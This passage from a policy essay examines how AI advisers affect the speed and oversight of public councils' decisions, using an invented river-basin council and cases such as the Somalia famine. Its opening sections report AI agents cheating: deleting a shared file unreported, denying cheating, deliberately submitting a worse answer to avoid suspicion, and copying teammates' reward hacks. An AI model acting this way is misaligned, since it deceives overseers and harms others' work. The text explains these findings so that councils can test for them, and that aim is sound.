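AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports the tracker's rates for two more models, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini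 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

At those rates, a secretariat that runs 500 analyses a year would get about 4 dishonest ones from GPT-6.2 Astra and 314 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A drought forecast offers different shortcuts from a shared file store, so the exact numbers are unreliable for planning. But the difference between the models is a good reason to ask which one a supplier's product uses, and to ask again after each update.

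Asking an AI system whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most did not admit it when asked.

A better check is to leave the system a shortcut and monitor whether it takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can identify cheating automatically. In the basin, the secretariat could ask for a forecast of a past drought and leave a file of the actual reservoir levels in a folder that the instructions forbid the system to open. It should record whether the system opens the file, because the forecast alone may not reveal this. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model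 obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A council that uses several AI advisers should keep them from seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An opposing case from a second system is therefore worth much less if that system can read the first one's working files. On hard questions, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, and a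 council could do the same.

### Detecting rubber-stamping

A council can start with its override log, which it already keeps if it tests itself against its adviser system. Say the invented council handles 80 files in a year, which gives 720 private first votes, and 100 of those votes differ from the recommendation. After the briefing, 90 of the 100 change to match it. Members may be deferring to the system, or the briefs may have been convincing. To find out, the council has to compare how often members give way to sound advice and to faulty advice. If they give way 90% of the time to both, they are not judging the advice, but if the rate falls to 20% for faulty advice, they are judging it very well.

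The difficulty is that a council may wait years to learn which advice was faulty.

The time members spend on each item is available immediately, but it can only show that a brief went unread. A member who had a 20-page brief open for 50 seconds did not read it. A long time proves little, since the file may have been open while the member was away. Even real attention may not help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people spent 6 or 7 seconds on a case when they saw only a verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when it came with an explanation, but they were not significantly more accurate.

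Planted errors let a council test whether its members catch mistakes without waiting for a real one. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. For a council, an auditor outside the secretariat puts a mistake into some of the briefs and keeps a sealed list. The mistake might be a gauge reading from the wrong year, a missing option or an unmarked weight. Members know that this happens but not when. The auditor reveals the mistake after the members have voted and before the decision takes effect, and the members then vote again on a corrected brief. The auditor should not plant errors in an emergency.

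Suppose members catch 24 of 30 planted errors. Their catch rate is 80%, but 30 is a small sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96, a standard formula for a 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 30, this comes to (0.864 ± 0.157)/1.128, or about 63% to 90%. Members could therefore be missing anywhere from one in ten of such errors to more than a third. At ten planted errors a year, the council needs three years to get even this imprecise an estimate. It could get a rough answer sooner by counting each member's private vote separately, although those votes would not be fully independent.

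A high catch rate means little if members object to everything. By the override formula, when the advice is right 90% of the time and members catch 80% of its errors, they improve accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 9% of the right recommendations. The auditor should therefore also count false alarms on the clean briefs. The types of error members miss matter too. Members who caught all 15 wrong numbers but only 9 of 15 missing options also score 24 out of 30, and they need help spotting missing options rather than checking arithmetic.

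### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is an extreme test of what it can mean for a human to make the final decision. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is about one every 86 seconds.

With Maven, 20 people can do work that used to take 2,000, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If 20 people worked through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, each target would get 48 hours. This is only an illustration, since planners may have approved many of the targets long before the war, and other officers may have reviewed them.

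At such a pace, "a human decided" could mean that an officer examined the evidence for one building, approved a list of several hundred, or approved the rules by which software compiled the list. Only the officer who examined the evidence judged the building. Even an officer who spends 29 minutes on a file may not discover that it is out of date, because finding that out takes a new photograph or a call to somebody who knows the place.

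One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

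Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. To find out whether anyone judged that target, investigators would need to know what information the approving officer saw, how old it was, how long the officer had to decide, and whether the warnings were in the file.

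## Finding where the time goes

Officers who get a new target every 86 seconds have too little time to judge. Most public councils have the opposite problem and take weeks or months over a decision. An adviser system that finishes its part within the hour may hardly shorten that. A council that wants to act sooner first needs to know which steps in its procedure take the time, and which of those are worth the wait.

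### Recognition, decision and implementation

Economists ran into this problem early, because help for an economy in recession can arrive after the recession has ended. In a 1948 proposal for stabilising the economy, Milton Friedman divided the delay in a government's response into three parts. Recognition lag is the time from when action is needed until somebody notices. Decision lag is the time from then until somebody decides what to do, and implementation lag is the time from the decision until it has an effect. Friedman did not use these names, and he counted work such as printing new tax forms in the second part rather than the third.

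In the invented river basin, recognition lag runs from the poor snowfall until members learn that a shortage is likely. Decision lag runs from then until they vote, and implementation lag runs from the vote until farmers pump less.

Friedman noted that recognition lag can be negative if somebody forecasts the problem before it starts, but he thought the forecasters of the time were too unreliable. He also suspected that quick decisions often have slow effects. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but the money takes a long time to change what people spend. Public works take a long time to organise, but they employ people as soon as they begin. He called much of this conjecture. If the lags are long and unpredictable, he warned, a government may end up stimulating an economy that has already recovered. Similarly, restrictions in the basin could start after the rains return.

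*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay differently. It covers AI in physical machines, such as the mobile robots that carry goods around a warehouse. A warehouse that uses these robots may keep all its workers but cut their hours or change their tasks, and employment statistics would not show either change.

| | Seeing the problem | Responding | Reaching the people affected |
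|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | From the need for action to its recognition | From recognition to action | From action to effect |
| Liu | *Observational lag:* until the effects of robots are reliably visible | *Institutional lag:* from a verified signal to a substantive response | *Distributive lag:* from measurable harm to the arrival of support |
| Invented basin | From poor snowfall to forecast | From forecast to vote | From vote to lower water use |

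Friedman's parts follow one another, so they add up to the total delay. Liu's lags can overlap, because distributive lag starts with the harm, which may come before anyone has responded or even noticed. Adding them up could therefore count the same month twice. Liu proposes ways to measure these lags but does not apply them to any sector.

Two of Liu's rules are still useful to a council. The first is that the lag ends only with something substantive, such as a new enforceable duty or the delivery of support, and not with public statements or preliminary consultations. The second is that speed has to be read together with coverage, since a council that answers every gauge alarm within a day is still slow if half the valley has no gauges.

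### What faster analysis saves

Suppose analysis takes a share s of the total time, and the adviser system makes it k times as fast. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s/k

The first term is the time spent on work that takes as long as before, and the second is the time the analysis still takes. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. The total cannot fall below 1 − s, however large k becomes.

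Suppose the invented council receives the forecast of a 0.4 chance of shortage after it has adopted its seasonal plan, so restrictions need a separate decision. That decision takes ten weeks: three for analysis, five for bargaining, and two for signing and carrying it out. If the adviser system doubles the speed of the analysis, the total falls to 8.5 weeks. Analysis ten times as fast would cut it to 7.3 weeks, and instant analysis to seven. Similarly, if the Emirati figure of 70% covers only drafting, and drafting takes a fifth of the whole process, laws arrive 14% sooner.

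The council may not save even the three weeks. If bargaining can only begin at a monthly meeting, a report that is ready early has to wait for the meeting. A secretariat that can produce analyses quickly may also send members more of them, so that members take longer to get to each one.

### What a week costs

The basin's earlier sums, with a cost of 10 million and avoidable losses of 50 million, assumed that the council acts at once. Now suppose each week of delay removes 5 million of avoidable loss, because the water is already gone. At a 0.4 chance of shortage, a week costs 2 million on average, and the expected gain after t weeks, in millions, is

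0.4 × (50 − 5t) − 10 = 10 − 2t

After five weeks, restrictions no longer bring a gain. After ten, they would save nothing and lose 10 million. Instant analysis shortens the procedure by 30%, so the vote takes effect in week seven, when restrictions would still lose an expected 4 million. Sensible members would drop the plan in both cases, so the basin gains nothing from the faster system in this case.

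Delay also raises the minimum chance of shortage that justifies restrictions, which is now 10/(50 − 5t) after t weeks. This threshold starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 after five weeks, 0.67 after seven and 1 after eight, when a shortage would have to be certain. A member who objects that a 0.4 chance is too low would be wrong in week one but right in week seven.

An earlier warning could help more than a faster analysis. If the same forecast arrived six weeks before the losses began to mount, the old ten-week procedure would finish in week four, with 2 million still to gain. This is Friedman's negative recognition lag, and one purpose of adviser systems is to improve forecasting. But earlier forecasts are usually less certain.

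### Why bargaining takes so long

Half of the ten weeks is spent getting people to agree. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. A new law needs the agreement of the parliament in Greece, and normally that of the House, the Senate and the president in the United States.

Each veto player accepts only what it prefers to the present situation, so change is possible only where everyone's acceptable options overlap. Suppose the basin has no restrictions yet and the parties are discussing a percentage cut in water use. The city wants 20% and prefers any cut below 40% to none, because 40% is as far from 20% as zero is. The farmers' association wants 10%, so it accepts any cut below 20%. If both have to agree, they can settle on any cut below 20%.

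Suppose an irrigation company that wants a cut of only 3% also gets a veto. It accepts only cuts below 6%, so the room for agreement shrinks to that range. Adding an environment ministry that wants 15% instead would change nothing, because its preference lies between those of the city and the farmers, so it accepts every deal they could both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". An extra veto player can shrink the room for agreement or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it.

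Voting rules matter for the same reason. Nine members who decide by majority form one collective veto player, because no single member's consent is required, while under unanimity each of the nine is a veto player. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, where governments in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which requires a large majority. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments also wanted a single market.

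The theory is about which changes are possible, and little of it directly concerns how long they take. Extending it to cover time seems reasonable, because a narrow range of possible changes takes longer to find and each party has to consult its own people. An absorbed player may only add delay. If the environment ministry takes a week to sign, for example, the plan is a week later and otherwise identical.

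AI oversight can itself add such players. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) suggests that as organisations add ethics committees, compliance units and audits for their AI, authority becomes more dispersed and problems take longer to reach someone who can act. The paper offers no data to support this, but a council that sends every recommendation through four such bodies should still know whether each can block it or only comment.

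### Somalia: early warnings and late money

In Somalia in 2010 and 2011, the response was late even though the analysis was early and correct. FEWS NET, which the United States funds, and a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization were monitoring the country for famine. They issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies between August 2010 and 20 July 2011, when the UN declared a famine (Bailey, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, 2012). In March 2011 they warned specifically of famine (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012).

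The emergency in Somalia caused about 258,000 extra deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, some 133,000 of them among children under five. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* gives a range of 244,000 to 273,000 for the total. Somalia had no systematic register of deaths, so the researchers used more than 200 surveys to estimate how far death rates had risen above normal. The rise began in October 2010. From May 2011 there were more than 20,000 extra deaths a month, so over 50,000 people had died in the eleven weeks before the UN declared a famine. FEWS NET's *258,000 died due to severe food insecurity* (2013) puts the peak at about 30,000 a month.

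Donors hardly responded to the warnings. By 20 July they had given $309 million to that year's UN appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given more in one month than in the previous seven. ENN found that funding across the region increased drastically only after heavy media coverage in June and July and the declaration of famine. Large relief programmes started even later, according to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

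Recognition lag was short, and most of the delay came between the warnings and the decision to pay. Bailey's interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning services help explain why. Officials who paid for early relief might have to answer for wasted money if the famine never came. If they did prevent a famine, they would struggle to prove it, and they could not have done it without other donors. Elected members can have similar reasons to wait before a vote.

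Waiting for certainty was also expensive. Bailey cites estimates for two other areas with similar droughts. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, then by the same rule as in the basin, acting early saves money once the chance of an emergency exceeds 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia.

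In some agencies it was unclear who had to decide. Staff forwarded warnings by email and could feel they had done their part. One person told Bailey that no paper trail showed whether anyone had made a decision.

Donors also had a political reason to hold back. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas, and under American law aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if aid reached the group. Funding for the region had fallen by half since 2008. Agencies did not ask for more, because they thought it politically unrealistic.

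More money alone would not have been enough. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, blame the war above all for turning a food crisis into a famine. They list five things aid agencies need to respond in time: presence in the area, access to the people, money, the capacity to deliver, and legal protection. All five were in doubt. The UN's World Food Programme had left the south in January 2010, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning. Nobody knows how many of the 258,000 people who died would have lived if donors had paid in March.

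The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia later admitted that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action", as UN News reported in *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013). FEWS NET, whose job is to improve warnings, concluded in its own review that without incentives to act early, such emergencies would probably continue however good the warnings were. That conclusion also applies to any council that hopes a better forecast will make it act.

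The analysts might have shortened the wait a little. Bailey found that donors responded to numbers of deaths and malnourished children, while the warnings dealt mostly with rain, prices and people "at risk". One donor official called a warning from February 2011 "not useful to unlock resources". To avoid this problem, a secretariat can report its forecasts in the terms members use to make decisions, such as households without water, along with the reservoir level.

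### When the subject changes in the meantime

Regulating AI is harder than responding to a drought, because the technology changes while officials are writing the rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

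The report's evidence ages quickly. In February 2026 it stated that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The EU's AI Act has been through several such changes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations and adopted the Act on 13 June 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products were due to apply a year later. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted a postponement of these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. It published the change on 24 July, nine days before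 the first deadline.

Deciding therefore took 38 months, and carrying out the high-risk rules will take at least 41 more. The longer part here comes after the vote, though critics of slow politics tend to complain about the negotiations. By Liu's standard, the lag for these duties has arguably not ended, since nobody can enforce them yet.

Some of the extra time may be useful, because companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. But by the time the duties apply, they will cover systems nobody had seen when the Commission drafted them. A council has the same problem if it takes nine months to review an adviser system and the supplier replaces the model every six.

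### What slowness is good for

Britain's reform of its probation service shows that acting too quickly can do harm. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) describes the £3.7 billion programme that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. It made 21 private companies responsible for low- and medium-risk offenders and paid the companies partly by results. The ministry ran no pilot and overrode the objections of probation staff.

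The ministry had promised to pay for something it could not properly measure, because reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. According to Gilbert, anybody who worked in the field could have predicted the failure.

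That is easier to say in hindsight. Probation staff did object, so the ministry had warnings here too. A longer consultation would have helped only if ministers had been willing to change the plan. A pilot might have been harder to ignore, but it would have had to be long because results were two years away.

Consultation can also win consent, which matters most when people have to carry out the decision themselves. Suppose 60% of the basin's farmers obey restrictions that the council imposes without warning, but 90% obey after a hearing that takes one week. If the share of losses avoided matches the share of farmers who obey, and the cost stays at 10 million, immediate restrictions gain 0.4 × 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 2 million. Restrictions after the hearing gain 0.4 × 0.9 × 45 − 10 = 6.2 million, about three times as much. But if the council needs five weeks to reach the same level of consent, the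 restrictions lose 1 million.

Slow procedures can protect minorities too. If small farms have a veto, the other water users can't put the whole burden on them in a single evening. *Veto players* also protect stability, and people who plant orchards need rules that last for years. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common view that the ability to change policies conflicts with the ability to sustain them. Tsebelis takes no side, arguing that people like stability when they like the present policy. A veto protects small farms from restrictions, but it doesn't help the households at the end of the pipe, who are also a minority and run out of water if nobody acts.

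### Whether groups are slower

A council might conclude that it should leave urgent matters to one person. Alan Blinder, an economist who had served on the committee that sets American interest rates, believed that committees were slow. He and John Morgan tested this in *Are two heads better than one?* by having students play two games, alone and in groups of five.

In one game, a computer drew balls from a virtual urn that held equal numbers of red and blue. Sometime in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and players had to say which. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for every draw they waited after the change. In the other game, players ran a simulated economy. They had to notice a hidden shock and raise or lower interest rates to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%.

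| | Alone | In groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: draws between the change and the answer | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Urn: right answers | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Economy: quarters before the first rate change | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Economy: first change in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The differences in speed were not statistically significant, but those in quality were. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made no consistent difference to speed and hardly any to the scores. *Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment at the London School of Economics, also found that groups of five decided better than individuals. It attributed part of the improvement to members learning from each other. In a later study by Blinder and Morgan, groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one.

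"No slower" here means that groups needed no more information than individuals did before they acted. The researchers were fairly sure that groups took longer by the clock. A council of nine should therefore need no more evidence than its chair would alone, but it still has to find a date when all nine members can meet.

The students also all wanted the same thing, because everyone in a group got the same score. In Tsebelis's terms, each of them was absorbed, so it is not surprising that unanimity took no extra time. But farmers and city residents want different things from the same river. If a council is slow, the experiments suggest that conflicting interests, the calendar and the number of outside signatures are more likely causes than its size.

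### Telling useful delay from waste

A step in the procedure is worth its time if

q × V > c

where q is the chance that the step improves the decision, V is what the improvement is worth, and c is what the delay costs. In the basin, c is 2 million a week. Suppose a week for hearing the farmers and revising the plan has a 50% chance of producing a better option, such as paying some growers to leave fields unplanted, which would save 5 million. The week is worth 2.5 million, so the council should hold the hearing. A second week with a 10% chance of a similar find is worth only 0.5 million, and it should not.

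Suppose the invented council's log shows that its five weeks of "bargaining" consist of that one useful week and four weeks of waiting for the next scheduled meeting. The procedure would take six weeks without the waiting, or seven with instant analysis but all the waiting, and both are still too long. With both changes it takes three weeks, and restrictions gain 4 million even before counting what the hearing adds. A council that tried only one change might wrongly conclude that speed made no difference.

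To find wasted weeks, the secretariat can record when each file reached a desk, when somebody started work on it, when it left, and what had changed by then. The gap between arrival and the start of work is nearly always waste. If a required signature has led to no changes in 50 files, the council should ask what it is for.

Some steps should stay even if what they change doesn't justify the time they take. A household that is about to lose its water should get a hearing whether or not it is likely to win. Other steps improve a plan before they take place, because staff write a better plan when they expect hard questions from farmers at a hearing. The log would show that such a hearing changed nothing, so the council would learn its value only if it abolished the hearing and the plans got worse.

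## Deciding faster while people keep the decision

In the invented river basin, members start to analyse and bargain only after a bad forecast. Yet most of the questions they bargain over, such as how deep a cut to make and how to treat small farms, don't depend on this year's snow. They could settle these before a bad forecast, when nobody knows whose fields will be dry. Several of the devices below move the human decision earlier in this way. Others reduce the number of people who have to agree, or change what happens if nobody answers.

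### Triggers

A trigger is a measurable condition that sets off an action, with both agreed in advance. The invented council would first write the order, including which users it covers and the size of each cut. Members would then choose which forecast to use, who reads it, and what level sets off the order. They would set that level at a 20% chance of a shortage, because restrictions are worthwhile above it. They would also give themselves a one-week veto window, and the order would go ahead unless they stopped it in that time.

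The forecast is 0.4, nobody objects, and restrictions start after one week. By the earlier cost-of-delay calculation, the basin gains 8 million, compared with 10 million if it had acted at once. Under the old ten-week procedure, it would have lost 10 million. This assumes that the orders are ready to send. If the secretariat needs another two weeks to sign and deliver them, the gain falls to 4 million.

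The window also raises the threshold. After a week's wait, only 45 million of losses are left to avoid, so restrictions save more than they cost on average only when the forecast is above 10/45, or about 0.22. At a forecast of 0.2, they lose 1 million on average. A council that wants to keep the week-long window should therefore set the trigger at 0.22.

A trigger fails if its number doesn't measure the problem. One tied to the reservoir level would not go off while private wells ran dry. A forecast that hovers around the threshold would turn restrictions on one week and off the next. The council can avoid that by requiring two readings above 0.22 to start restrictions and a fall below 0.15 to end them.

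The most serious weakness of a trigger is that it gives more real authority to whoever produces the forecast. An update to the adviser system that moves the figure from 0.19 to 0.23 would start restrictions even if the river had not changed. The secretariat should rerun old cases after every update, and someone using a separate method should confirm the figure before the week begins.

### Restrictions that prove unneeded

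At a forecast of exactly 0.2, four out of five activations are not followed by a shortage. If the council acts at once, the five activations cost 50 million and avoid 50 million in the one year with a shortage, so they break even. Most activations will happen at higher forecasts. If those average 0.35, about 65% will turn out to be unnecessary, but the trigger is still well worth having.

Runs of unneeded activations are harder to explain to the public. If each activation has a 0.2 chance of being needed, there is a 51% chance that the first three all prove unneeded, and even 13 in a row would prove unneeded slightly more than 5% of the time. At 0.35, the chance for the first three is still 27%. If the council has not explained this beforehand, it may well have to drop the trigger after the third, however sound the forecast, because critics will say that the system gives false alarms and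 the record will seem to support them.

Before it first uses the trigger, the council should therefore tell the public that "up to four times in five, we will restrict water and the shortage will not come". Each order can then repeat the forecast chance of a shortage, the cost of restricting water and the loss that restrictions might prevent. After the season, a hydrologist from outside the secretariat should estimate how low the reservoir would have fallen without restrictions, since the restrictions may be why it is full in September. The council should publish a running tally of the results, including the bad years.

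Compensation also helps, as long as farmers get it whether or not the shortage comes. If the council paid only after false alarms, every payment would look like an admission that it had made a mistake.

It can also make false alarms cheaper by splitting the action into two stages. Once the chance reaches 0.15, staff check meters and warn the largest users. This first stage might cost 200,000, while the second costs 10 million.

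### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

The best-documented use of triggers is in humanitarian aid. In Somalia, donors had warnings but had not agreed on what they would do in response. Before the 2020 monsoon in Bangladesh, aid agencies wrote their plans and budgets, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund promised to pay if forecasts for the Jamuna river crossed two thresholds.

Agencies were to get ready at the first threshold, when a global model that forecasts about ten days ahead showed a more than 50% chance of a severe flood. They were to act at the second, when Bangladesh's own flood warning centre forecast, about five days ahead, that the river would rise well above the official danger level.

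The forecasts crossed the first threshold on 4 July and the second a week later. The fund released about $5.2 million within hours, whereas appeals after a flood usually take weeks to raise money. Shortly before the water peaked, the World Food Programme sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each by phone. Other agencies handed out animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) compared recipients of the cash with similar households that got none. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on costly terms. Households that received the money even a day earlier seem to have done somewhat better.

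This is good evidence that a small payment before a flood helps. It is weaker evidence that the timing matters, because no group received the same $53 one month later, and the only evidence on timing comes from differences of about a day in when people were paid. Nobody assigned the payments at random, so the researchers had to compare whoever got the money with whoever didn't. We also can't tell from one activation, which was followed by a real flood, how often the trigger would misfire.

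For a council, the speed matters most. People still made every decision that involved judgement, including which river, which thresholds, how much money and who should get it, but they made them before July.

### Veto windows and silence procedures

A veto window also works without a trigger. The secretariat sends members a draft order, the reasons for it and a deadline, and the order takes effect unless enough of them object by then. The council doesn't have to wait for its next meeting. But its role changes from approving actions to stopping them, so members have to object in time to prevent a mistake.

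The number of objections needed to block a draft determines how much power each member has. Diplomats often use a silence procedure, in which a single objection is enough. When the pandemic kept the UN General Assembly from meeting in March 2020, its members agreed to adopt drafts this way, allowing at least 72 hours for objections. They soon adopted a resolution on global solidarity, but several states objected to a rival Russian draft, which stopped it. Since any state can block a draft, all 193 are veto players in Tsebelis's sense, and the procedure is fast only for drafts that no state objects to.

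The World Trade Organization went to the other extreme. Under the older rules, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995, member countries have had to adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. That made rulings almost impossible to stop until December 2019, when the organisation's appeals body was left with too few members to hear cases. Since then, losing countries have blocked rulings by appealing to it. The invented council might settle between the two extremes by letting any three members call a video meeting within 48 hours and letting five stop the order.

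But nine members who say nothing may have read the draft and agreed, or they may be on holiday and not have seen it. The council can require at least five to confirm that they have read it, which takes little effort. If fewer than five do, the matter can pass to the chair and then to a live meeting, much as Cybersyn's timed alarms were meant to pass to higher levels of management.

The council should also choose carefully what happens when nobody answers. In the basin, a missed shortage costs four times as much as a needless restriction, so it makes sense for restrictions to go ahead by default. But a household's water should stay on unless someone approves cutting it off.

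A longer window gives members more time to catch an error, but a week costs 2 million when the forecast is 0.4. If catching an error would save 10 million, a week is worth it only if members have at least a 20% chance of catching one. Three days cost about 0.9 million, so a 9% chance is enough. Three days is probably the better choice unless members have to consult people who are hard to reach.

### Delegation within a mandate

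A council can let a few members decide within limits set by the whole council, instead of changing the default. Britain's government, for example, sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank of England sets the interest rate. The invented council could let three members order cuts of up to a fifth of the full restrictions, for at most 21 days, and require them to report to the next meeting.

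If the benefit is proportional to the cut, starting a fifth of the restrictions four weeks early is worth 0.2 × 4 weeks × 2 million per week, or 1.6 million. That benefit is modest, but getting it doesn't require new software or waiting until nine people can meet.

Delegation fails when small decisions add up to a policy the full council never approved. Five consecutive 21-day orders would last 105 days, so the mandate needs a limit for the whole season. The three committee members also see the adviser system's output every week, while the other six see only a summary. After a year or two, the six may simply accept whatever the three propose. Rotating the committee's places helps prevent this. The farmers' representative should not be left off the committee just to make it faster.

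### Package votes and American military bases

When bargaining causes the delay, it can help to hold a package vote, in which members accept or reject several measures together. Suppose a pipeline repair is worth 6 million to the city and costs the farmers 2 million, while a payment scheme for unplanted fields is worth 6 million to the farmers and costs the city 2 million. If both sides have a veto and vote on each measure separately, both measures fail. If the measures pass as a package, each side is 4 million better off.

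The United States used this method to close military bases. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the country had too many, but each member fought to keep the bases back home. After Congress gave itself more say over closures in 1977, the Pentagon could close hardly any major bases for a decade. Under a 1990 law, the defence secretary proposed a list, and an independent commission held hearings and could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

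Congress did not block a list in any of the five rounds between 1988 and 2005. In the last round, the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution that would have stopped the list. That list went from the Pentagon's proposal to a binding decision in 180 days, from 13 May to 9 November 2005. The Pentagon then had almost six years to carry it out, so the procedure shortened the political stage but did little to speed up implementation.

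It didn't guarantee a good list either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2012 that the one-time costs of the 2005 round had grown from $21 billion to about $35 billion. Expected net savings over twenty years had fallen from almost $36 billion to about $10 billion. Over the following decade, Congress refused repeated requests for another round.

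A package can pass even if it includes a measure that leaves everyone worse off. If a measure that costs each side 3 million were added to the city and the farmers' package, each would still come out 1 million ahead, so the package would pass, although both would be better off without the addition. Whoever assembles a package can therefore hide harmful measures in it. The commission's open hearings partly guarded against this, and a council that votes on packages should also publish the estimated effect of each measure separately.

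### Emergency powers and automatic review

An emergency power lets someone act first and get approval afterwards. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In the basin, the chair alone could order restrictions for seven days. In a sudden crisis, such as a burst dam or a poisoned intake, restrictions could then start without waiting for the veto window to pass.

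An expiry date on a power works only if someone other than its holder decides whether to renew it. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have routinely renewed many of them. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter design in which each renewal needs a larger majority in the legislature, rising to 80%. A council of nine might require five votes for the first renewal, six for the second and seven for the third. The drawback is that in a long drought, three members could end restrictions at the third renewal even if the other six rightly consider them necessary.

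Automatic review applies the same idea to ordinary rules. The rule comes back to the members on a fixed date or after an event, such as the third activation of a trigger. It either continues unless they change it or lapses unless they renew it. Review doesn't save time when the rule is first made, but it means mistakes stay in force for less time. It also makes quick decisions easier to accept, because they don't have to be right forever.

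When a council schedules too many reviews, they become a ritual. Reviewing twenty rules every year, at two hours each, takes 40 hours, which is more than the 36 hours in twelve monthly meetings of three hours. The invented council should review the trigger and the emergency power every October, and most other rules every few years.

### AI representatives at machine speed

All these devices leave people at least some time, either before the problem or just after it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) worry about cases where people have none. For example, a powerful company's AI system could secure permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. The paper suggests that AI representatives, working from a model of what the public values, could negotiate conditions with such a system in real time.

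The model might come from moral graph elicitation, a method that a group led by Oliver Klingefjord has tried out. A language model interviews people about a hard choice and asks what they would pay attention to when making it, which helps draw out the concerns behind their slogans. Participants then judge whether a person in that situation would become wiser by moving from one value to another. Their answers form a graph of which values people consider wiser in which circumstances. An AI representative would extrapolate from this graph to a new case and record its reasons so that they can be audited later.

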